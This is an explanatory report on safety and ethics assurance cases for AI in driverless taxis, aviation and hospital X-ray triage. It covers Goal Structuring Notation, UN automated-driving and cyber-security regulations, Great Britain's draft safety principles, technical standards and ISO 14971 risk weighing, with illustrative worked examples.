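# Assuring AI in transport and healthcare: ethical requirements, security and verification

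## What assurance means for AI that can harm people

Assurance means giving people justified confidence that a system has some property they care about. In engineering that property is most often safety, but *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to ethical acceptability as a whole. Assurance usually produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and the method is now also used for AI that steers vehicles, helps to fly aircraft or helps doctors decide whom to treat first.

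A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe, not absolutely safe. A society could probably reach absolute safety only by giving up hazardous activities altogether, as Wilkinson points out in *Safety Cases* (2002). British regulators expect risks to be "as low as is reasonably practicable", which takes cost into account but requires an operator to be ready to spend more on reducing greater risks. The draft of a recent United Nations regulation on driverless vehicles put the line at "unreasonable risk", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley. Under either test, some risk remains after all the protective measures, and much of a safety case is devoted to arguing that this residual risk is low enough to accept.

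The operator has to write the safety case, because it creates the risk and nobody else knows the installation well enough. An independent regulator with the power to stop the activity then looks for flaws in the case. Tests of the finished product supply only part of the evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft rests on the engineering decisions behind it and a birdstrike test is one step among many. In their account, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system leaves service.

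### How safety cases spread

Safety cases came out of a change in how Britain regulated dangerous work. A traditional rule prescribes the precaution. Wilkinson gives the example of a 1965 regulation on power presses, which barred anyone from using a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the means open. The Factories Act 1961, for example, required secure fencing for every dangerous part of machinery, without listing the parts or describing the fence. Prescription can work well, and many people credited the power press rules, together with active inspectors, with a dramatic fall in accidents. It works less well where technology changes faster than regulators can write rules. There, a regulator may do better to set the goal and require the operator to show in a safety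 case how the installation meets it.

The nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. A fire at Windscale in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965. The Act of that year requires a plant to have a licence before it can run, and by the time Wilkinson wrote, a standard licence condition required the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

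Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later an accident at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive. The resulting British regulations of 1984 made manufacturers write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the major accidents these could cause and the measures against them. In 1988 the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men on a North Sea oil platform, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry brought safety cases to the offshore industry. Habli and colleagues trace their use on the railways to the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and their use in high-rise housing to the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people.

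Accidents are not the only reason safety cases have spread. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews six industries, reports that the Ministry of Defence wrote them into its procurement standard in 1996 and describes early interest in healthcare, for infusion pumps and health information technology. Porter and colleagues attribute the car industry's requirement, in the standard ISO 26262, to the growing complexity of vehicle electronics and of the supply chain. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, with a safety case at its centre, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have also taken up the term. The spread of the method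 does not prove that it works. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes a safety case for a British military aircraft that missed obvious risks before a fire killed all 14 people on board.

### A robotaxi and an X-ray queue

Two invented systems make these ideas concrete; all figures about them are illustrative.

In the first, a company runs driverless taxis in a city centre. In each car, a neural network called the pedestrian detector uses camera images to locate people, and a separate planner uses those locations to steer and brake. The users are the passengers and the staff who watch the fleet from a control room. Affected groups are sets of people who share a position towards the system and may gain or suffer from it. Here they also include child pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists, drivers behind the taxi, and residents who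 have the fleet on their streets but may never ride in it.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. Sidley says the draft UN rules emphasise defining this domain. For the taxi, it might be mapped streets in one city centre, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight or lit streets at night, and dry weather or light rain. Fog, snow and motorways would be outside it. A safety case must cover those conditions too, at least by showing that the car detects when it is leaving its domain and stops safely.

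A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards a person its detector has missed. The car may still not hit the person, because they may step back or another sensor may detect them. Engineers add protections to stop hazards from leading to harm, but these sometimes fail. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona.

The other system is a hospital tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency. Its users are radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and they start at the top of the list. Emergency doctors wait for their reports. Patients are the main affected group, and when the tool moves one patient up the list, somebody else moves down. The operational design domain is frontal images of adults from the emergency department's two scanner models, which excludes children's X-rays and images from any other scanner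 model.

Here the typical hazard is that an image of a collapsed lung stays low in the list while the radiologist works through routine ones. The harm comes from the delay and depends on how people actually work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of infusions in intensive care, in which the written procedure required nurses to wait for a prescription, but doctors told them to go ahead without one in emergencies. Radiologists may also read an image out of order when a colleague telephones. A safety case that assumed the official workflow would therefore misdescribe how the hospital works.

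### Drawing the argument

Gaps in an argument are easy to miss in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, lays the argument out as a chart of shapes and arrows. The reference work is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). A very small case for the pedestrian detector could contain the following elements.

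| Label | Element and shape | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal, the main claim (rectangle) | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe for use in the robotaxi. |
| C1 | Context (box with rounded ends) | The robotaxi's operational design domain |
| S1 | Strategy, the reasoning step (parallelogram) | Argument over each way in which the detector can create a hazard |
| A1 | Assumption (oval with an "A") | Missed people and false reports are the only such ways. |
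| G2 | Goal, a sub-claim (rectangle) | The detector reports at least 99.9% of pedestrians by the time they are 30 metres away. |
| G3 | Goal, a sub-claim (rectangle) | False reports cause at most one emergency stop per 10,000 km. |
| Sn1 | Solution, a pointer to evidence for G2 (circle) | Test results on labelled images |
| Sn2 | Solution, a pointer to evidence for G3 (circle) | Logs of road trials |

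Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by". They run from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each sub-claim to its evidence. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of", and connect C1 to G1 and A1 to S1. Loops are not allowed, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

Read strictly, the chart means that if G2 and G3 are both true, then G1 is true, and that the test results in Sn1 are enough to establish G2. C1 applies to everything beneath G1, so if all the test images come from dry days, Sn1 does not establish G2 for light rain. A critical reader would also challenge A1, which is wrong because a detector can report a real person in the wrong place, or too late for the car to stop. Adding sub-claims about position and timing, each with its own evidence, would fix this. The notation lets other people examine the author's reasoning, but SCSC is explicit that it cannot make an argument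 true.

### Safety, security and ethics

Both sub-claims in the example concern a detector that nobody is trying to fool. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety concerns unintended harm, from causes such as design flaws or unfamiliar conditions, while security concerns deliberate attack. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the recipient can recompute to detect corruption by noise. A checksum doesn't stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one. Stopping the forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, trials of the taxi in the rain show how often rain hides a pedestrian, but they show little about how the detector would perform against a person who searches for its worst case by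 trying one printed pattern after another until it fails.

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 draws the boundary differently, counting malicious use among safety risks. Accidents and attacks can cause the same harm, but an assurance case needs different evidence for each, because engineers can measure how often bad weather occurs, while attackers adapt. A safety claim also rests partly on a security claim, since someone who hijacks a car can crash it. Training a model to withstand attacks can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, and openness that helps engineers find faults can also help attackers find them. Despite these links, Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have mostly developed separately.

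Ethics is about which harms, benefits and limits on choice are acceptable, and for whom. Porter and colleagues base PRAISE, their template for ethical assurance cases, on four principles from biomedical ethics. These require that the system do no unjustified harm, that it benefit the people it affects, that it respect their capacity to live by their own reasons, and that benefits and risks are shared fairly among them.

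A system that avoids harm can still fail in every other respect. A robotaxi that never leaves the depot injures nobody, but it has no benefit either. If the fleet has no room for wheelchairs, wheelchair users in the city centre bear some of the risk but can't use the service. Habli and colleagues give risk without benefit as a combination that an ethical argument should rule out. Loss of choice can also become a safety problem. Radiologists who feel unable to disagree with the ranking will stop catching its mistakes, which the hospital was probably relying on them to do.

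An AI tool can improve average safety figures while making outcomes less fair. Suppose 100 urgent X-rays a week each wait four hours. With an AI tool that reorders the queue, 90 of them wait one hour and ten wait six, all ten from patients with a disease that was rare in the training data. The average wait falls from 4 hours to 1.5, so a safety claim about the average holds. Porter and colleagues define a use of AI as ethically acceptable only if no affected stakeholder could reasonably object to it, so they would ask whether these ten patients could. They say this is a higher bar than much proposed regulation sets. The test depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable objection, because almost any change to a queue gives somebody a complaint.

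### Why machine learning strains the older methods

Long-established safety practice assumes a high degree of control over a system and its surroundings. Habli and colleagues observe that where automation was partial, it also relied on a human overseer as a central protection. A driverless taxi has no overseer in the car, and machine learning causes problems for this practice even in hospitals, where the overseer remains.

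In conventional software, engineers write the rules, and a reviewer can trace a safety requirement to the code that meets it. The pedestrian detector is instead trained on labelled images, by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until the network's outputs match the labels. In general, no single parameter represents "person". The images determine much of what a design document used to specify, which is why Habli and colleagues make justifying the training and test data a central part of their assurance argument for such models. If the images include few wheelchair users, the detector may fail to recognise them, and a reviewer cannot find that fault by reading the code.

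Engineers use machine learning largely because they cannot fully specify the task themselves. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system that uses a neural network to spot wildfires, with a requirement that it identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures in the area of interest. The requirement sets the share of fires the system must find, but nobody could write out in full what a wildfire looks like in pixel values, through every kind of smoke and over every kind of terrain. Engineers therefore have to judge correctness from labelled examples, which are only a sample of what the system will encounter. The images it receives in service have no labels. A runtime monitor, which watches the system as it works and triggers a safe response when something is wrong, therefore has no true answer against which to check an image classifier.

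A change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network's right answer wrong, and attackers can exploit this. Engineers therefore can't assume that a network will handle nearly identical inputs alike, in the way they assume that a bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine. In a toy model, a detector multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of size 0.001, some positive and some negative. It adds up the results and reports a person if the total passes a threshold. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.004, about one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total drops by 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 0.4, so the detector misses a pedestrian whose score was 0.3 above the threshold. If the same changes go up or down at random, they nearly cancel, and the total typically moves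 by about 0.0013, roughly 300 times less. Real networks are far more complicated, but many of them respond to small changes in a given image similarly enough for the effect to appear. A detector can therefore pass a long series of tests with random noise and still fail on a change computed to fool it.

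## Finding the rules for vehicles and aircraft, and the ethics in them

A robotaxi company may know that a computed pattern can fool its pedestrian detector and still have no clear duty to act on it. Its duties depend on which rules apply, and no single document lists those rules. For a fleet in a British city, the relevant documents include an Act of Parliament, a draft set of principles under that Act, two United Nations regulations and several voluntary standards. Ethical requirements appear throughout these documents, though they are rarely called that, while most of the security requirements are in separate documents.

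### Making a register of the rules

A practical first step is to build a register with one row per clause. Each row records the clause's wording, its legal status, the party it binds and the evidence it requires. The author then marks a clause E if it concerns who may be harmed, who benefits or who gets to choose, and S if it concerns deliberate attack. Many clauses, such as those on lamp brightness, get neither mark.

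The E marks take judgement, because the ethical content often lies in an ordinary word. For example, the European Union has rules on type approval, the official check that a vehicle design must pass before sale. For fully automated vehicles, these rules require the manufacturer to document that the driving system is free of "unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users". Somebody has to decide which risks are reasonable, and the words "other road users" give people outside the car a claim to protection alongside its paying passengers.

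The author then compares the two sets of marks, looking for ethical clauses that no security clause requires the system to meet during an attack. Suppose one clause forbids disproportionate risk to any group and another requires protection against cyber attack. The company could satisfy the first with accident statistics for each group and the second with a security audit, yet still miss a printed pattern that makes the detector overlook wheelchair users ten times as often as other pedestrians. The assurance case therefore needs a further claim, required by neither clause, that no group faces disproportionate risk during an attack.

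### The UN rules on automated driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that take over the whole driving task. The UN rules for such systems exist in two versions with matching technical requirements. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

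The June decisions did not yet bind any manufacturer. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start bringing the text into national law, but may decline if it gives written reasons. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that Regulation 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. If adopted, it would enter into force at once, so the register should show it as pending until the end of January 2027.

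The rules cover systems from "Level 3" upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, a driver may look away from the road in some situations but must take over when the system requires it. The rules therefore cover the driverless taxi but not ordinary lane-keeping assistance. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's summary, adds that the system must drive safely throughout its operational design domain, in normal and critical situations and when something fails.

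Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. For the robotaxi, these would specify, for example, who may release a new version of the detector and what happens after a control-room operator reports a near miss. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must examine the safety management system, which must cover the driving system's whole life. The safety case must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and in-service monitoring checks that case against what happens on the road.

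Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because nobody can stage enough near-collisions with real children. The rules therefore set credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones. An engineer might compare stopping distances for the same braking manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator. Credibility also has an ethical side that this comparison would miss. If every simulated pedestrian is an upright adult walking at a steady pace, a million successful runs give almost no evidence that the vehicle is safe around a wheelchair user or a running child.

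#### How safe is a careful driver?

The general standard in Regulation 185 is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The regulation describes this as a "general concept", and the manufacturer has to work out what it means for its system. A British proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), offers two ways to do so. A manufacturer can compare its system with a reference driver, which is a model of how a good driver would react, or assess whether the system behaves as a good driver is expected to.

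The choice of reference driver can change the verdict on a crash. Respondents to a British call for evidence said courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable reaction time for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. A reference driver with that reaction time covers 1.6 × 11.1 = 17.8 metres before braking. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second (an illustrative figure), it needs another 8.8 metres to stop, so this driver hits the child.

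A taxi that normally reacts in 0.5 seconds would travel 5.6 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking, 14.4 metres in total, and would stop in time. If a software fault makes it react as slowly as the reference driver, it hits the child but still passes a comparison of reaction times. An assessor who looks at behaviour would also ask whether a careful driver would have slowed down earlier, on seeing children on the pavement. A later version of the proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, does not presume that any one approach is better and lets manufacturers combine them. The safety case therefore has to state which comparison it uses and why, and a critical reader should check which crashes would be treated as acceptable under that comparison.

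#### Who counts as a road user

In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the standard's definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some wondered whether cars would have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a later meeting. Under the annex, a car must be able to handle a dog, but including animals in the definition would also require the risk to the dog itself to be reasonable.

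#### What remains unsettled

Even a final regulation can leave gaps in the register. A British paper of September 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, the company and the authority will have to agree on what counts as proof. The drafters' guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) dates to November 2026, covers the structure of safety cases and the evidence for them, and may settle some of these questions.

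Japan has raised the concern that investigators may be unable to trace the cause of a crash inside an "end-to-end" system, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. The invented robotaxi avoids part of this difficulty because its detector is separate from its planner, so engineers can test the detector alone. The Netherlands has suggested an audited "AI management system" that would regulate data, training and updates through company processes, without a new approval for each model update. That would spare manufacturers long delays. But a process audit alone would not show that an updated detector still recognises wheelchair users, so the safety case would also need test results for each version.

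### Vehicle cyber security under Regulation 155

The main UN rule on cyber attacks against vehicles is Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. An authority first audits the manufacturer's cyber security management system, which covers how the company identifies threats, deals with them and watches for attacks while the vehicles are in use. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then present a risk assessment, protections against the risks it found, and tests of those protections. The usual method for the risk assessment comes from ISO/SAE 21434. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes Regulation 155 and its companion on software updates, Regulation 156, as audit-based and very different from conventional vehicle rules.

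A 2023 amendment to the regulation improved its explanations and examples of spoofing threats, in which an attacker feeds a vehicle false signals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) also describes a proposal under which authorities would refuse to approve a vehicle if a different authority had certified the manufacturer's cyber security management system. One authority would then be responsible for both the manufacturer's processes and the vehicle.

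It is less clear whether Regulation 155 covers the printed pattern that fools the pedestrian detector. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Someone wearing the pattern on a coat hasn't broken into any component. The camera records the coat correctly, and the network performs the calculation that its parameters specify. A narrow reading would therefore leave the pattern out of the threat analysis, but a broader one would include it because the attacker is exploiting software that runs on an electronic component. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 a UN working party approved a supplement clarifying the regulation's scope, so the company should read the newest text before relying on either reading. Including the pattern is safer because the harm to a pedestrian is the same under both.

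The new rules on automated driving seem to leave most of cyber security to Regulation 155. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vendor of vehicle security products, describes them as requiring cyber security throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. A vendor's summary is weak evidence of what a regulation contains, so the register should quote the clauses. If the description is right, the standard for road users and the detailed duties to protect against attackers are in different regulations, and the company has to connect them in its own argument.

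### Great Britain's draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026. The draft has no legal effect until Parliament approves it, and the department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027. Section 1 of the Act requires the secretary to have "particular regard" to the statement when judging whether a vehicle can travel safely and autonomously. Section 38 requires the secretary to assess each year how the national fleet performs against it. The principles therefore guide a government decision and are not pass-or-fail rules for manufacturers.

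The Act aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with them than without them. The department chose the minimum standard, which requires vehicles to be only as safe as such a driver, although some respondents to its earlier call for evidence considered this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. It argued that a careful and competent driver is already better than the average one, since the average includes people who are distracted or impaired, and that nobody has defined a higher standard in a way that an authority could measure. It added that a tougher British rule would go beyond the UN regulation and could delay vehicles that might save lives.

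#### Risk to each group

Two of the ten principles clearly deserve an E mark. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 is that they should interact safely with everyone, "particularly those most at risk in the event of a collision". It mentions pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

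The word "disproportionate" appears to permit a proportionate increase in risk to some groups, but the department writes in its commentary that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which appears to rule out every increase. If robotaxis halved injuries among car passengers but raised those among cyclists by 2%, the fleet would fail the commentary's standard, though a manufacturer could argue that it met the principle. The company needs to choose a reading before it can turn principle 6 into numbers, and the stricter one is easier to defend to cyclists.

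The Department for Transport reports that 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question in the call for evidence supported a principle on equality and fairness. Several doubted whether vehicles would recognise everyone equally well. They worried that sensors might miss children because of their height, and that a system might not identify wheelchair users, guide dogs or people who move in unusual ways. Opponents argued that the UN rules already dealt with fairness, or that it had nothing to do with road safety. The 85% figure is less representative than it appears, because 65 of the 80 responses to the call came from organisations, and the department classified none of those organisations as a disability group.

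The draft principles treat fairness mainly as a matter of collision risk. One respondent wanted a fairness principle to also cover fair pricing, help with boarding and service in neglected areas. The department also left passenger wellbeing out of the principles because it considered other parts of the framework more suitable. A fleet with no room for wheelchairs might therefore satisfy principles 6 and 7, and an ethical argument of the kind Porter and colleagues propose would have to address the exclusion of wheelchair users separately.

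#### Why there is no numerical target

One suggestion was to require vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to match the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport declined, mainly because early fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results. It also said that a benchmark is hard to choose when risk varies between types of road, and that there have been problems with collision data from some police forces. Collision counts also come too late to help with authorisation, which happens before a vehicle has driven at scale.

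A calculation with illustrative figures shows that the argument about fleet size is strong. Suppose human drivers in the taxi's city kill or seriously injure one pedestrian per 50 million km. If the taxis were equally dangerous, their chance of driving *n* million km without such a collision would be e^(−*n*/50). That chance falls to 5% at about 150 million km, so a fleet with no such collisions must drive that far before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. A hundred taxis that each cover 60,000 km a year would take 25 years. Showing that they are safer for wheelchair users, who suffer only a small share of these deaths and injuries, would take far longer.

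However, the same consultation cites research on a much larger fleet abroad. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports that, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers have. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so differences can be detected sooner by counting them. The department cautions that the findings concern one operator and may not carry over to Britain. Still, they suggest that its reasons for not setting a number are stronger for the first authorisation than for the annual reports, once British fleets have grown. The draft sets no safety outcomes for those reports beyond the two aims in the Act.

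#### Leaving out security and explanations

The draft contains no principle on cyber resilience, the ability to withstand attacks, or on explainability, the ability to show why a vehicle acted as it did. The Department for Transport believes that both belong elsewhere. For cyber security, it refers readers to its separate work on the wider regulatory framework, but in the consultation it does not say where explainability belongs. Of the 61 respondents who answered a question on this approach, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed. The department reports that many supporters considered type approval and authorisation better suited to judging cyber resilience.

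Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring for attacks after sale, which weakens some critics' objection that type approval is a fixed checkpoint while attackers keep adapting. The critics also argued that the regulation was designed for vehicles with human drivers. This is only partly right, since the Vehicle Certification Agency lists certain light four-wheeled vehicles as within the regulation's scope only when they have automation at Level 3 or above. But the critics have a point about the consequences of an attack. If an attacker blinds a driver-assistance camera, the driver may still see a pedestrian, whereas a robotaxi has no driver to notice.

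Respondents argued for explainability on grounds of public trust and ethical oversight, saying that without it, people could not properly check whether safety decisions were fair. For example, if a car brakes late and hits a wheelchair user, investigators need to know whether the detector missed her, reported her in the wrong place, or reported her correctly to a planner that gave her too little room. Each fault needs a different remedy, and only some would affect wheelchair users as a group. A robotaxi company can give investigators this information by logging the detector's outputs along with the planner's decisions, whether or not the final statement requires it.

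Separating the subjects makes regulatory sense, because cyber security specialists are better placed to judge attacks than people who assess driving. But the secretary could find that a vehicle meets principle 7 on evidence gathered without any attacks, while the cyber assessors approve its defences without considering which pedestrians an attack would endanger. Some respondents complained that the approach treated safety and security as late compliance checks, when they should be part of the design from the start. A combined argument would have to show that the risk to each group stays acceptable under the attacks in the company's threat model. The British standard PAS 11281 addresses part of that problem.

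### California and the federal rules

American federal law has no equivalent to type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA asked in July 2026 for comments on topics for new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and accessible design, and the comment period runs to July 2027.

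California has gone further. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless vehicles, and the state's 2026 rules add a safety case to that process. The older permit rules already required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles met industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyber attacks. A safety case also gives officials the argument behind the manufacturer's conclusion, which a certificate leaves out, so they can look for a step that fails.

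### The technical standards

Engineers use several standards to produce the evidence that these rules require. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but a company that ignored them would have to explain that decision after a crash.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the subjects that a safety case for a self-driving vehicle has to address and common mistakes to avoid. It also requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance, but leaves the company to choose its own safety targets and defend them. Much of the ethical content therefore lies in that choice.

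ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. On a wet night, every part of the robotaxi may work as designed and the detector may still miss a cyclist because its design does not handle reflections on the road well enough. The standard requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such failures, improve the design and show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger blocking a door, but not deliberate attacks. The acceptance criterion deserves an E mark because an overall figure such as "fewer injuries than human drivers cause" can hide an increase in injuries to cyclists.

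ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to AI components. For the pedestrian detector, the engineers would derive safety requirements from the hazards of the whole car, specify the training and test data, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. The data specification can address the concerns about recognising children and wheelchair users. If it names these groups, a reviewer can count the images of each and demand separate results for them.

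ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the whole automated driving system. It gives guidance on designing the system to be safe and on verifying and validating it, and it treats safety as dependent on cyber security. It is therefore well suited to connecting the detector's test results with the safety of the car, though a developer still has to work out what an attack would mean for each group of road users.

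### Ethics by name in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addresses ethics more explicitly than the rules for road vehicles do. Its 2024 concept paper gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, such as a tool that locates the runway in camera images for pilots. Applicants are to carry out an ethics-based assessment, which the agency adapted from the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. The assessment covers whether the system could make users over-reliant, treat people unfairly, mishandle personal data or cause staff to lose skills. The paper has separate objectives on information security, under which applicants identify threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety.

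The questions about skill and reliance apply well to the cockpit. If pilots let the runway tool guide every landing, they may land less well when it fails, so a concern about their working lives is also one about safety. Fair distribution of physical risk is less prominent here. Passengers in the same aircraft share most of its risk, whereas a robotaxi can protect the people inside it by endangering a pedestrian. A company that copied the aviation checklist for its taxis would need to add questions about people outside the vehicle.

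In November 2025 the agency moved from guidance towards rules by opening a formal consultation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. One purpose of the proposal is to align aviation with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice does not bind applicants until the agency adopts its contents, so a register should mark the ethics-based assessment as "proposed".

The table sets out how a register for the robotaxi and the runway tool might begin, with whole documents in place of single clauses.

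| Rule | Ethical content | Security content | Evidence demanded | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | No unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users; safety of a competent and careful driver | Mostly left to Regulations 155 and 156 | Audited safety management system, safety case, credible tests, in-service monitoring | Regulation 185 pending until early 2027; the global version needs national law |
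| UN Regulation 155 | Protection from harm through cyber attack | Threat analysis, protections, monitoring for attacks | Audit of processes; risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type | Binding where a party applies it, as the EU does |
| EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles | No unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users | Regulation 155 applies alongside | Manufacturer's safety documentation, safety management system, tests | Binding in the EU |
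| Great Britain's draft safety principles | Principle 6 on risk to groups; principle 7 on people most at risk | None; the government deals with it elsewhere | Careful and competent behaviour at authorisation; annual review of the fleet | Draft of June 2026; needs Parliament's approval |
| California's permit rules | Safety of passengers and the public | Certification of defences against cyber attack | Safety case | Binding in California |
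| UL 4600 | Company must defend its own safety targets | Security as a subject within the safety case | Safety case and independent assessment | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Choice of acceptance criterion for remaining risk | Excludes deliberate attacks | Analysis and tests of conditions that trigger failure | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Choice of whom the data represent | Relies on separate security standards | Data specifications, test results and an argument for each AI component | Voluntary |
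| ISO/TS 5083 | Acceptable risk from the whole driving system | Security as a condition of safety | Verification and validation of the whole system | Voluntary |
| EU aviation agency's AI proposals | Over-reliance, fairness, privacy, loss of skills | Threats specific to machine learning | Ethics-based assessment; security risk assessment | Guidance of 2024; formal proposal of November 2025 |

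## Finding the rules for medical AI, and the ethics in them

The company that makes the X-ray tool can build the same kind of register as the robotaxi company, with E marks for ethics and S marks for security, but the basic test is different. Vehicle rules mostly compare a machine with a careful human driver, while medical device rules weigh a product's benefits to patients against the harm it may cause them. A tool that reorders a queue is hard to judge this way because it helps some patients by making others wait longer.

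### Weighing benefit against risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A manufacturer first writes down its criteria for acceptable risk. It then works out what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates each risk and reduces those that fail the criteria. To reduce a risk, it tries safer design first, then protective measures, and finally warnings and training. For the X-ray tool, a design change might be retraining the model on more images of collapsed lungs. A protective measure might send any image that has waited two hours to the top of the queue, and a warning might list the conditions the tool most often misses.

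If a residual risk still fails the criteria and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may gather evidence that the benefits of using the device outweigh the risk. If the evidence doesn't support this, the risk stays unacceptable, and the manufacturer has to change the device or restrict its use. The manufacturer also has to judge all the residual risks together. The standard lets the manufacturer set the level of acceptable risk, within the limits of the law, so the manufacturer's criteria should get the first E in the register.

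Those criteria matter a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. A hospital takes 400 urgent chest X-rays a year, and delay seriously harms 2% of these patients, or 8 people. The tool ranks 380 of the images high and 20 low. If delay now seriously harms 0.5% of the patients ranked high and 10% of those ranked low, the expected number harmed each year is 1.9 + 2 = 3.9, about half the earlier figure. But 40 of the 400 patients have a pacemaker, which makes the model less reliable, and they account for 12 of the 20 low rankings. Among these 40, the expected number harmed each year rises from 0.8 to (28 × 0.005) + (12 × 0.1) = 1.34, an increase of two-thirds.

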